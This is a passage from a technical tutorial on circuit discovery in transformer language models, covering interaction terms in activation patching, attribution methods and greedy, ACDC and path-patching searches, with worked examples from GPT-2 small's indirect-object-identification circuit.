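A set of k components has 2^k − k − 1 such terms, since there are 2^k subsets and the formula leaves out the empty set and the k single components. The four-component example has 11, of which eight are zero:

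| Group | Interaction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D and N | −0.5 | Once D is patched, N already writes 0, so patching N costs nothing instead of 0.5 |
| N and B | +1.5 | Once N is patched, B writes 1.5, so patching B costs 1.5 instead of nothing |
| D, N and B | −1.5 | Once D is patched, B no longer backs up N, so their interaction falls from 1.5 to 0 |

These sum to −0.5, the set remainder. Pairs alone would have given +1.0, which has the wrong sign.

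As the number of heads grows, there are soon too many terms to measure them all. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 67,108,837 terms, and all 144 heads have about 2 × 10^43. Researchers therefore measure selected pairs, or treat groups of heads as single units. To find how one head interacts with a group, they can measure the head's effect with the group intact and again with the group patched. Gong and colleagues show that the difference between the two effects is the sum of every term that links the head to members of the group.

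Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured pairs in the IOI circuit, using pABC prompts. Patching S-Inhibition head 8.6 alone costs 1.214 logits and Induction head 5.5 alone costs 1.082, but their interaction is −0.503, so patching both costs about 1.79 instead of 2.30. Head 8.6 depends on information that 5.5 provides, so the separate scores count some of the same damage twice. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head have negative interactions. (The sign convention is the reverse of the one for a component and its bypass, where this kind of dependence gives a positive interaction.)

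All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a Negative Name Mover head have positive interactions. Head 10.7 normally lowers the logit difference, so patching it alone raises the logit difference by 1.25. Once head 8.6 is patched, patching 10.7 raises it by only 0.62.

The results for the backup heads are less uniform. Patching the three Name Movers raises the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup. But the change is at most 0.02 for heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four backups that behave most like Name Movers. Their negative single-component interactions had suggested that they were redundant with the Name Movers, but this test shows no sign of that. The result could depend on the replacement, since each patched Name Mover still writes the output it would produce on another prompt.

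Whether an analysis needs interaction terms depends on the model and the behaviour. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) suggests starting with an additive prediction, testing it on combinations of components not used to fit it, and adding interactions only if the error is large enough to justify them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, adding the interaction between the Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers improved predictions more than adding either of the other two interactions tested. On refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, a calibrated additive prediction explained 98.3% of the variance, and adding pairwise interactions did not detectably improve it.

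### How removing more can cost less

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also patched whole groups of heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of clean and pABC prompts and recomputing the MLP outputs.

| Patched heads | Loss of logit difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 | ±0.14 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 | ±0.08 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 | ±0.15 |

Patching every head did less damage than patching the circuit alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. If we treat the circuit and the other heads as two units, the theorem leaves a single interaction between them, measured at −2.52 (±0.08). Adding this to the effects of patching the circuit alone (4.75) and the other heads alone (1.44) gives the table's 3.68 for patching every head, up to rounding.

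Only attention heads move information between positions. If all 144 are patched with outputs from a prompt about other people, nothing brings "Mary" or "John" to END, and the average logit difference should be close to 0. A loss of 3.68 therefore puts the clean value at about 3.7, near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported. Patching the circuit alone lowers the logit difference by 4.75, to about −1.1, so the model now favours "John".

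The other 118 heads cause this overshoot. They still receive information from the clean prompt, and when the circuit is patched they push the output towards "John". Patching them too raises the logit difference by 1.08, back to about 0. When the circuit is intact, patching them lowers it by 1.44. The interaction is the difference between these effects, −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52. Heads that copy names indiscriminately might favour "John" because it occurs twice in the prompt, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

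The −2.52 is computed with each group as one unit, so it leaves out interactions within the groups and is not the set remainder of all 144 heads. The single-head effects of the circuit's 26 heads, taken from the researchers' list, add up to about 5.66. Their joint effect is 4.75, so the circuit's own set remainder is about −0.91.

### What a remainder near zero can hide

Suppose B made up for all of N's loss instead of three quarters of it, with the rule b = d(2 − n). Patching N alone would then have no effect, and N's component remainder would be −2.0. D's would still be +2.0. The separate effects would be 2.0, 0, 0 and 0.6, which sum to the joint effect of 2.6. The set remainder would be 0 because the interaction of +2.0 between N and B would cancel the three-way interaction of −2.0 among D, N and B.

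*attributing to interactions with gcpd and gwpd* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris) explains what can be inferred from removing heads separately and together. If the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, either the heads don't interact or their interactions roughly cancel. Otherwise, some of them interact, but the comparison doesn't show which.

The IOI circuit has a lot of this cancellation. The 36 negative pairs described above sum to −3.49 and the eight positive pairs to +2.62, for a net of −0.87. These 44 pairs don't explain the circuit's set remainder of −0.91, even though their net is close to it, because the remainder also includes 281 other pairs and all the larger groups.

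A small set remainder also says nothing about interactions with components outside the set. Gong and colleagues compared joint and summed effects on IOI prompts where GPT-2 small's intact logit difference was 2.57:

| Removed heads | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Set remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 8 Backup Name Movers | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

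Removing both the Name Movers and the backups is the only way to see how much the model relies on having one group or the other. Someone who tested only the Name Movers would find their effects almost perfectly additive and might conclude that they contribute little. The backups also look additive when tested alone.

The choice of set can matter even within one list of heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, reports that removing its top six heads together had only 17% to 24% of the summed effect of removing each alone. For the top ten, the figure was 96% on one of the three kinds of sycophancy it tested. A ratio near 100% is weak evidence that the heads' effects on the logits add up, because the paper measures effects by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change. On this measure, removing two heads that shift the logits equally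 in the same direction, without interacting, would have about twice their summed effect.

Averaging the remainder over prompts can also hide interactions, because a positive remainder on one prompt can cancel a negative one on another. Averaging the absolute values as well as the signed ones would reveal this cancellation.

### Why scores that add up exactly don't solve the problem

If a set of components has a nonzero remainder, their separate patching effects don't sum to their joint effect, so no scores can both sum to the joint effect and equal the effect of removing each component on its own. Some methods still divide the joint effect exactly among the components, but the exact sum results from how they assign credit for interactions.

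*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model that recognises a study room. The model's score is 3 if there is a book, plus 2 more if there is also a desk and a lamp, for a total of 5. Removing the book lowers the score by 5, and removing the desk or the lamp lowers it by 2. These separate effects sum to 9 because each one includes the full 2 points of the interaction. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides those 2 points equally, giving the book 3⅔ and the desk and lamp ⅔ each. These values sum to 5, but removing the lamp still lowers the model's score by 2, not ⅔.

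A simpler way to get an exact sum is to patch components one after another, leaving each patch in place, and credit each component with the further loss its patch causes. The table compares both methods with DLA and separate patching in the four-component example.

| Component | DLA | In order D, N, B, P | In order N, B, D, P | Shapley | Patched alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
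| N | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| P | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The attributions from each of the first four methods sum to 2.6, but their values differ for every component except P. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in a method that reveals groups of inputs one at a time. The total is exact for any order and any baseline, but each group's share can change with both.

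The Shapley value avoids the choice of order by averaging over all orders. Its score of 0.25 for B shows that B matters in some circumstances, but doesn't predict the effect of patching B, which is 0 in the intact model and 1.5 once N is patched.

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, gets an exact sum without patching anything, by dividing the probability of a predicted token among layers. Let f(h) be the token's probability when the final normalisation and unembedding act directly on a hidden state h, skipping any layers in between. The score of layer j is

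f(hⱼ) − f(hⱼ₋₁)

where hⱼ₋₁ is the hidden state at the previous layer the user selected, or a baseline for the first one. When we add the scores, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves the final probability minus the baseline probability. The sum is exact for probabilities, whereas DLA's is exact only for logits, and it needs no frozen normalisation scale.

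The cancellation would work for any sequence of hidden states, so the exact sum is not evidence that the scores describe how the model uses its layers. The function f contains no attention or MLPs, so a layer's score includes only what the unembedding can read immediately, not information that later layers will use. With the logit difference in place of the probability, the method would give the same scores as DLA in the four-component example, including 0 for D. A layer's score also depends on which layers the user selects, because it includes the contributions of any skipped layers just before it.

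Nguyen acknowledges that the method leaves out a layer's effects through later layers. Activation patching includes these effects, but DLA, which Nguyen recommends to readers who want a layer's total causal effect, also leaves them out. Nguyen proposes testing whether removing the layer where a prediction emerges, according to the method, lowers the token's probability more than removing other layers, but leaves this test for future work.

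## How does a greedy search turn scores into a circuit?

A score describes one component, but a circuit's behavior depends on how its components interact. There are too many sets of components to test them all, so researchers usually search greedily. At each step, they add or remove the component that scores best at that point, and they never reconsider earlier choices.

To test a circuit, the experimenter runs the model on the clean input and patches every component outside the circuit. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains, measured here as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences. Components in the circuit may not keep their clean outputs, because they can depend on patched components. In the four-component example, N's output is twice D's, so patching D to 0 also sets N to 0, and a circuit that contains only N has a logit difference of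 0.

### Keep the top k by score

The simplest procedure needs a score for every component and a number k.

1. Score every component in the intact model.
2. Sort the components by the absolute value of their scores.
3. Keep the first k and patch the rest.

The score can be direct logit attribution, a patching effect or a gradient estimate. Sorting by absolute value keeps components that lower the logit difference, such as the Negative Name Movers. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that sorting by signed scores would give a circuit that performs better but leaves out part of what the model does.

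The search stops at k pieces, and the researcher has to choose k. Mueller and colleagues test circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model, to avoid relying on one choice. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, sets a target level of performance and uses binary search to find the shortest list of top-scoring pieces that reaches it. For a list of 32,000 pieces, this takes about 15 tests. Binary search is reliable only if adding lower-ranked pieces never makes the circuit worse.

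### Add the piece with the largest gain

The second procedure, forward greedy search, measures the pieces again after every choice. It needs a pool of candidate pieces, a way to score a whole set of them, and a maximum set size.

1. Start with an empty set.
2. For each remaining candidate, score the current set with that candidate added.
3. Add the candidate that gives the highest score.
4. Repeat until the set reaches a target score or the maximum size, or until no candidate improves it.

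The set's score can be its faithfulness, or the damage that patching the whole set does to the model. A component that duplicates something already in the set adds little to either score, even if its individual score is high. A component that works only with a partner adds nothing until the partner is in the set.

The repeated measurements take many more runs. Choosing 26 of 144 heads requires 144 tests for the first head, 143 for the second and so on, for a total of 3,419 tests for each pair of prompts.

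### Prune connections from the output backwards

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the whole model and remove what it can do without. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works on connections, or edges, instead of components. A connection runs from a sender to a later component or to the output. Each receiver reads a sum of earlier outputs, so an experimenter can replace one term for one receiver and leave it unchanged for the others:

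input to v = [sum of z(u) over connections u → v in the circuit] + [sum of z′(u) over the other connections into v]

Here z′(u) is the sender's output in the corrupted run and z(u) is its output in the current run. The two can be partly alike because the sender may also receive some corrupted inputs in the current run.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. The number is high because every component can send to every component in later layers, and because each attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. A head matches the query at its current position against the key at each position it can attend to, which sets the attention weights. It copies the values from those positions.

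ACDC needs this graph of connections, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, a measure of how far the circuit's output is from the full model's, and a threshold τ.

1. Start with every connection in the circuit.
2. Visit the components in order, from the output back to the input.
3. For each connection into the current component, remove it and run the circuit again.
4. If the distance from the full model's output grows by less than τ, leave the connection out. Otherwise put it back.
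5. Stop when every connection has had its test.

Conmy and colleagues normally measure the distance by KL divergence. ACDC can test the connections into a component in any order, but the order affected the result in one of their experiments. They started with the latest layers. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and they included all five types of component in the published circuit.

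The four-component example has six connections, if we assume D and P can always read the prompt. In the table, the distance is the loss of logit difference and the threshold is 0.1.

| Connection tested | Further loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 | Remove |
| N → output | 2.0 | Keep |
| P → output | 0.6 | Keep |
| N → B | 0 | Remove |
| D → B | 0 | Remove |
| D → N | 2.0 | Keep |

The remaining circuit keeps the full 2.6. Patching N as a whole caused a drop of only 0.5, because B compensated for the rest. Removing only N's connection to the output causes a drop of 2.0, because B still receives N's normal output and so doesn't compensate. Removing a component's connection to the output therefore measures its direct effect, which DLA approximates.

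### Score every connection, then build a connected graph

ACDC runs the model once for each connection. The fourth procedure, which Syed and colleagues call edge attribution patching, instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the connections at once. It works as attribution patching does for components, except that it takes the gradient at the receiver's input. It then sorts the connections by absolute score and keeps the top k.

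The top k connections may not join up. In the example, the gradient estimates equal the exact effects of removing each connection from the intact model:

| Connection | Score |
|---|---|
| N → output | 2.0 |
| N → B | −1.5 |
| P → output | 0.6 |
| D → N | 0.5 |
| B → output | 0 |
| D → B | 0 |

The top three edges are N → output, N → B and P → output. B then has no route to the output, and N writes nothing because it has no input from D. Only P contributes to the output, and the circuit keeps 0.6.

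Hanna and colleagues solve part of this problem by building the circuit backwards. Their algorithm takes the scored connections and a number n.

1. Start with only the output in the circuit.
2. List the unused connections whose receiver is already in the circuit.
3. Add the one with the highest absolute score, along with its sender.
4. Repeat until the circuit has n connections.
5. Remove any component that has no input from within the circuit, and repeat until none is left.

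With n = 3, this picks N → output, P → output and D → N, which keep the full 2.6. N → B is never a candidate, because B is not in the circuit. In experiments on GPT-2 small, the researchers found that this search gave more faithful circuits than keeping the top n. They aimed for circuits with 1% to 2% of the connections and at least 85% of the model's performance.

Building the circuit backwards guarantees that every component has a path to the output, but not that it has one from the input. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a similar search on a graph with a separate copy of each component at each position. It starts from the output at the last position and ends by removing everything that has no path from the embeddings. Hanna and colleagues think that finding the exact best connected circuit is probably NP-hard, which would mean that no known method could do it quickly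 for a large model.

Connection scores can also be used to rank components. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the absolute scores of all the connections into and out of each component. In the example, N gets 4.0, B 1.5, P 0.6 and D 0.5. B now has a score because N → B counts towards it, but D comes last even though N can write nothing without it.

The four procedures differ greatly in how much computation they take.

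| Procedure | Stops when | Computation per prompt pair on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Top k components | It has k components | 1 run with plain DLA scores, or 156 patched runs with patching effects |
| Largest gain | The set reaches a target or maximum size | 3,419 patched runs for 26 of the 144 heads |
| ACDC | It has tested every connection | About 32,500 patched runs |
| Gradient scores and a connected graph | It has n connections | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |

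Building the graph in the last row takes no further runs, but testing the finished circuit takes one. Hanna and colleagues also used a more careful version that averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted and clean inputs, which took about five times as long as the basic version.

### Path patching

A backwards search can start with DLA, which finds the components that write the answer directly into the final residual stream. Path patching then finds the components that feed into those, and the researcher repeats this step for each new group.

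Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the IOI circuit. It measures how much one head, the sender, affects the output through chosen receivers, which can be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final residual stream. It takes four forward passes.

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the clean prompt and do the same.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted output in place, while holding every other head at its clean output. Let the MLPs and normalisations recompute, and record the receivers' new values.
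4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back to normal, and set the receivers to the recorded values. Let everything after them recompute and read the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third pass blocks every route that goes through another head. In the fourth pass, the experimenter changes only the receivers, so any drop in the logit difference must come through them. If the receiver is the final stream, the fourth pass only has to apply the last normalisation and the unembedding.

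The first two passes are reused for every sender, so scoring all 144 heads against one set of receivers takes at most 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 passes for each pair of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged each score over more than 200 pairs.

They also used path patching for their first step, although DLA would have taken less compute. The two scores differ because path patching to the final stream recomputes the normalisation scale and includes how MLPs respond to the change in the head's output, while DLA leaves out both effects. The difference may not matter much for a first list of heads, but a head that affects the output mainly through an MLP could have a low DLA score and a high path patching score.

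In the four-component example, both methods score N at 2.0 and P at 0.6 in the first step. The next step is to find what feeds N. When N reads D's corrupted output, it writes 0. B still reads D's clean output, so it writes 1.5 when recomputed, and the logit difference falls by 0.5. No other component feeds N. The search therefore finds D even though DLA gave it 0. Because of B's response, D's score is only 0.5, much smaller than its patching effect of 2.0.

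### Tracing the IOI circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues applied this step repeatedly, using pABC prompts as the corrupted ones.

| Receivers | Heads found | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Final stream at END | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name Movers |
| Final stream at END | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative Name Movers |
| Name Movers' queries at END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-Inhibition |
| S-Inhibition heads' values at S2 | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | Duplicate Token and Induction |
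| S-Inhibition heads' keys at S2 | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | "Fuzzy" members of the same two groups |
| Induction heads' keys just after S1 | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous Token |

The scores from the first step showed only that five heads wrote strongly for or against the right name. To find out what the heads did, the researchers compared how much each one attended to a name with how far its output pointed along that name's unembedding vector. This second quantity is DLA for a single name, without the normalisation. The correlation was above 0.81, so these heads wrote more of a name when they attended to it more.

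They then tested whether the heads would copy any name. They passed the residual stream at a name's position through each head's value and output maps, as if the head attended only to that name, and checked which tokens the result favoured. For the three Name Movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The researchers next had to choose whether to trace the Name Movers' values, keys or queries. The values seemed only to carry the name to copy. The keys at "Mary" are computed before either name repeats, so they can't encode which one does. They therefore traced the queries at END and found four heads there. Patching all four through the queries made the Name Movers attend more to S1 and less to "Mary", so the researchers called these four heads S-Inhibition heads.

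These heads attend mostly to S2, so they might carry the identity of the repeated name, the position of its first occurrence, or both. Wang and colleagues built prompts that changed one kind of information at a time and patched the four heads' outputs from them. The average logit difference, normally 3.55, fell to 1.77 when they reversed the name information and to −0.99 when they reversed the position information. A simple sum fitted all six combinations they tried fairly well:

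logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original information and −1 for the reversed information, and the name variable is 0 when the name is random.

The researchers used this result to decide what to look for one step further back. Patching the Duplicate Token and Induction heads with reversed position information caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-Inhibition heads in the same way. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8% of the effect. The earlier heads therefore seem to supply the position information that the S-Inhibition heads pass on.

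Wang and colleagues missed the backup heads on their first pass through the model and found them when they removed all three Name Movers to check for missed copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%, so they repeated the first step on the damaged model and added the eight heads that now had the largest direct effects and were not already in a group. An ordinary greedy search would not have repeated the first step.

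The same procedure has worked in a larger model, GPT-2 medium. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) applied it to IOI and to a task that asks for the colour of one of three objects. They found every type of IOI head in the larger model. When they kept the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 were the same. On the colour task, tracing back from the heads that copy the answer led to a different group of heads, which attend to the word "color" and the name of the object in question.

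To check this group, Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention from the last position to the words of the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what the model would get by picking one of the three colours at random. Blocking the same attention in three randomly chosen heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9% on average.

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (*Every Component is a Lookup*, 2026) trace the route backwards without patching. They start with each component's direct contribution to the output and divide it among the earlier components that shaped it. For an attention head, the match between a query and a key is a sum with one term for each component that wrote at the key's position, so they can pass credit back in proportion to these terms. They repeat this until all the credit reaches the input tokens. The method needs only one forward pass. On GPT-2 small, it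 recovered three links between groups of heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, including whether each link ran through queries, keys or values.

The method takes much less compute than path patching, but its results depend on the rule for dividing credit, and the paper compares six versions of that rule. The method also doesn't directly measure what would happen if a component's output changed, so patching is still useful for testing the routes it finds.

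### Two components from two lists

The four-component example shows why using both scores can help. Suppose we limit the circuit to two components and compare three rules for choosing them.

| Rule | Pair chosen | Logit difference kept | Share of 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two by patching effect | D and P | 0.6 | 23% |
| Top two by DLA | N and P | 0.6 | 23% |
| Top one from each list | D and N | 2.0 | 77% |

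Patching misses N because B mostly compensates for its loss, and direct logit attribution misses D because D writes nothing directly to the output. With either method, the circuit includes only one half of a chain that needs both D and N, so only P contributes.

Taking the top component from each list gives both halves, and is the best of the six possible pairs. The next best pair, D and B, keeps 1.5 because B takes over when N is missing.

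The example shows that the scores can complement each other, but combining them doesn't always find the best circuit. In a different model, D might feed two name movers that write 1.0 each, with no backup, while two other components write 1.5 and 0.8 based on the prompt alone. Patching ranks D first with 2.0, and DLA ranks the 1.5 component first. A circuit of those two components keeps only 1.5, because it has no name mover to use D's signal. The two prompt-based components would have kept 2.3.

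Tracing backwards avoids this particular mistake because it adds a feeder only after finding the component it feeds. In the original example, the search would start with N and then add D, if the researcher followed N's inputs before adding P.

### Ranking by DLA and choosing by patching

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, October 2026) combines the scores differently, using DLA to shorten the list of candidates and interventions to choose among them. The goal was to find heads that respond to the balance of evidence in a prompt. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, some B and the rest C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request to answer "various" or "successful", neither of which was right. The study sought to explain the count effect, which is how much the logit difference between the two answers changes when the number of Bs rises from 50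 to 150.

The search had three stages.

1. Rank all 384 heads of Pythia-410M by how much their direct contribution at the last position changed between the two counts, and keep the top 192. This is a contrast DLA score without the final normalisation.
2. Intervene on each of these heads separately and keep 48.
3. Run a forward greedy search on the 48 and stop at 12 heads or fewer.

At each step of the greedy search, the researchers scored a set of heads in two ways. Let Δ be the original count effect, Δ₀ the count effect when the set's outputs are zero, and G the change in the logit difference when each head in the set gets its average output from the other count:

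removal = 1 − |Δ₀| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − G| / |Δ|

Recovery was averaged over both directions, from the high count to the low one and the reverse. The search maximised the mean of removal and recovery, and stopped at the first set with a removal of at least 0.85 and a recovery of at least 0.70. If no set met both thresholds, it returned all 12 heads and marked the result as a failure.

| Order of the symbols | Heads chosen | Removal | Recovery |
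|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 |
| Random | 7 on average | 0.866 | 0.823 |

Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer had removal scores of 0.02 to 0.07. The heads clearly matter, but the search missed its removal target when all the Cs came first, even with 12 heads.

The most relevant comparison is with sets of the same size chosen from one ranking alone. Each score in the table is the sum of removal and recovery, so a perfect set would score 2.

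| Order of the symbols | Greedy search | DLA ranking alone | Patching ranking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1.880 | 1.880 | 1.865 |
| All Cs first | 1.414 | 1.352 | 1.285 |
| Alternating | 1.830 | 1.765 | 1.695 |
| Random | 1.689 | 1.611 | 1.520 |

The gain over DLA came entirely from better recovery. In the last three rows, the greedy sets had recovery scores 0.083 to 0.111 higher, but removal scores 0.018 to 0.049 lower. The greedy search also had an advantage because it chose sets by the same measures the table reports. Testing every candidate at every step takes up to 510 set evaluations, while each ranking needs only one list. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of heads but not the amount of computation, and that they can't tell how much of the gain comes from the greedy search and how much from the joint score.

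They also tested whether the heads mattered for ordinary language. The model read 16 short reports and answered whether more of them supported one state, such as "open", than another, with 77.2% accuracy. The search had chosen eight heads using only symbol prompts with yes/no answers. Removing them lowered accuracy on the language task by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets. Removing eight heads chosen on the language task itself lowered it by 15.2 points. The two tasks therefore seem to share some heads, although these heads might only help the model write "yes" or "no" rather than weigh evidence.

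Li and colleagues warn against treating the sum of a set's DLA scores as the effect of intervening on the set. They compared the two quantities on 500 sampled sets for each order of the symbols. The correlation was 0.84 to 0.92 when they removed the heads and 0.76 to 0.88 when they patched them. These correlations are high enough to make DLA useful for a shortlist, but they could be this high even if every sum were 50% too large.

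## When does greedy search pick the wrong circuit, and how much does it cost?

Greedy search can pick the wrong circuit when a component's value depends on which other components are in the circuit. The four-component example is small enough to check every possible circuit. The table gives the logit difference left after patching every component that isn't listed.

| Circuit | Logit difference | Share of 2.6 |
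|---|---|---|
| D, N or B alone; N and B | 0 | 0% |
| P, alone or with one other component; N, B and P | 0.6 | 23% |
| D and B | 1.5 | 58% |
| D and N; D, N and B | 2.0 | 77% |
| D, B and P | 2.1 | 81% |
| D, N and P; all four | 2.6 | 100% |

### Adding one component at a time

A forward greedy search starts with an empty circuit and adds P, the only component that contributes anything alone. It then stops because adding any other single component doesn't improve the result. N writes nothing without D's signal, and D's signal has no effect unless the circuit includes N or B to read it. The final circuit keeps 23% of the logit difference, although D and N together would keep 77%.

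If the search has to continue until it has three components, D, N and B tie for its second choice. Choosing D or N leads to D, N and P, which keep everything. Choosing B leads to D, B and P, which keep 81%.

Testing pairs as well as single components would solve this case, because the pair D and N would be the best first move. But the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would add 10,296 pairs to test at the first step, and pairs are enough only when two components can produce an effect by themselves. The longest route in the IOI circuit runs through four heads (Previous Token, Induction, S-Inhibition and Name Mover), and there are about 17 million sets of four heads.

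The search could instead score a set by the damage that patching it causes. Greedy search would then pick D and P, because patching those two removes the whole 2.6, even though they keep only 0.6 as a circuit.

### When greedy addition has a guarantee

Write F(S) for the logit difference that a circuit S keeps, measured from the fully patched model so that F(∅) = 0. F is monotone if adding a component never lowers it. F is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a component adds at least as much to a small circuit as to any larger circuit that contains the small one:

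F(S ∪ {c}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {c}) − F(T), whenever S is part of T and c is not in T

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if F is monotone and submodular, choosing k components greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best k components.

The proof compares S, the set the search has built so far, with O, the best set of k components. Adding all of O to S would give a value of at least F(O), because F is monotone. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each member of O to S separately sum to at least F(O) − F(S). At least one of these k gains is therefore at least (F(O) − F(S))/k, and the greedy choice gains at least that much. Each step thus closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap between F(S) and F(O). After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e.

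For k = 2, the same formula guarantees 75% of the best score. The best pair in the example is D and N, with 2.0, so the search should reach at least 1.5, but it gets only 0.6. The example is monotone, since no circuit in the table gets worse when it gains a component. It isn't submodular, because N adds nothing to an empty circuit but adds 2.0 to a circuit that contains D. The proof fails after the search chooses P, when the gap to the best pair is 1.4. The proof requires D or N to add at least 0.7 at that point, but neither adds anything.

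Both conditions fail for GPT-2 small on IOI. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured that S-Inhibition head 8.6 matters less once Induction head 5.5 is patched. Head 8.6 therefore adds more to a circuit that includes head 5.5 than to one that doesn't, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

Monotonicity fails because some heads lower the logit difference. For example, restoring only the 118 heads outside the published circuit lowers it, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to this model and task. Greedy search may still do well, but only experiments can show whether it does.

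### Removing one component at a time

Pruning starts from the whole model, so D and N are both present when the search tests either one. This avoids the problem with adding components, but the result can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose the search removes a component whenever doing so lowers the score by less than 0.55.

| Test | From the output backwards | From the input forwards |
|---|---|---|
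| 1 | B costs 0: remove | D costs 2.0: keep |
| 2 | N costs 2.0: keep | N costs 0.5: remove |
| 3 | D costs 2.0: keep | B costs 1.5: keep |
| 4 | P costs 0.6: keep | P costs 0.6: keep |
| Circuit | D, N and P (100%) | D, B and P (81%) |

In the forwards order, the search tests N while B can still compensate, so N looks dispensable and the search removes it. B is then essential, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit describes what the model would do without N, whereas in the intact model N writes 2.0 and B writes nothing. The two orders give different circuits for any tolerance between 0.5 and 1.5.

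In this example, the forwards circuit is measurably less faithful. If B made up for all of N's loss, both circuits would score 100% on faithfulness. Direct logit attribution could still distinguish them, because it would give N a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0 in the clean run.

Working backwards helps when a backup responds to another component's output. The backup must come later in the model than that component, so the search tests it first, while it is still idle. The order doesn't help when two components always send the same signal and either would be enough, and the search then removes whichever it tests first.

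A tolerance for each removal also doesn't limit the total loss. With a tolerance of 0.65, the forwards search removes N, which loses 0.5, and then P, which loses 0.6, so the total loss is 1.1. ACDC also applies its threshold to each removal, so its losses can add up too.

### Which connections each search can find

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues generalise these cases by classifying a component's incoming connections by how they combine. They add ADDER gates, in which each connection makes its own contribution, to AND gates, which need every incoming connection, and OR gates, which need only one.

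Connections in an AND gate have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, those in an OR gate have a smaller one, and those in an ADDER gate have an effect equal to the sum. A search that adds pieces therefore has trouble with AND gates, and one that removes pieces from a clean run has trouble with OR gates.

Chen and colleagues work out which gates can be recovered by greedy search, ranking by gradient scores, and learned masks. Learned masks use training to decide on all the connections at once.

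| Search | Patching direction | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | Noising | All | Some | All |
| Gradient scores | Noising | All | None | All |
| Learned masks | Noising | All | Some | All |
| Greedy search | Denoising | Some | All | All |
| Gradient scores | Denoising | None | All | All |
| Learned masks | Denoising | Some | All | All |

Under noising, greedy search and gradient scores treat an OR gate with two input connections differently. Greedy search removes one connection without changing the output, then keeps the other because the gate now depends on it. Gradient scores are computed in the intact model, where removing either connection alone has no effect. Both scores are close to 0, so ranking by them drops both connections and the gate stops working. Denoising reverses the roles of AND and OR gates.

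The smallest circuit that keeps the model's behaviour contains every AND and ADDER connection, but only one connection from each OR gate. Greedy noising searches for this circuit, which helps explain why the method is so common. But a circuit that has to include everything the model could use also needs all the OR connections.

Chen and colleagues looked for these gates in GPT-2 small by finding circuits for IOI by noising and by denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little damage. For ADDER connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

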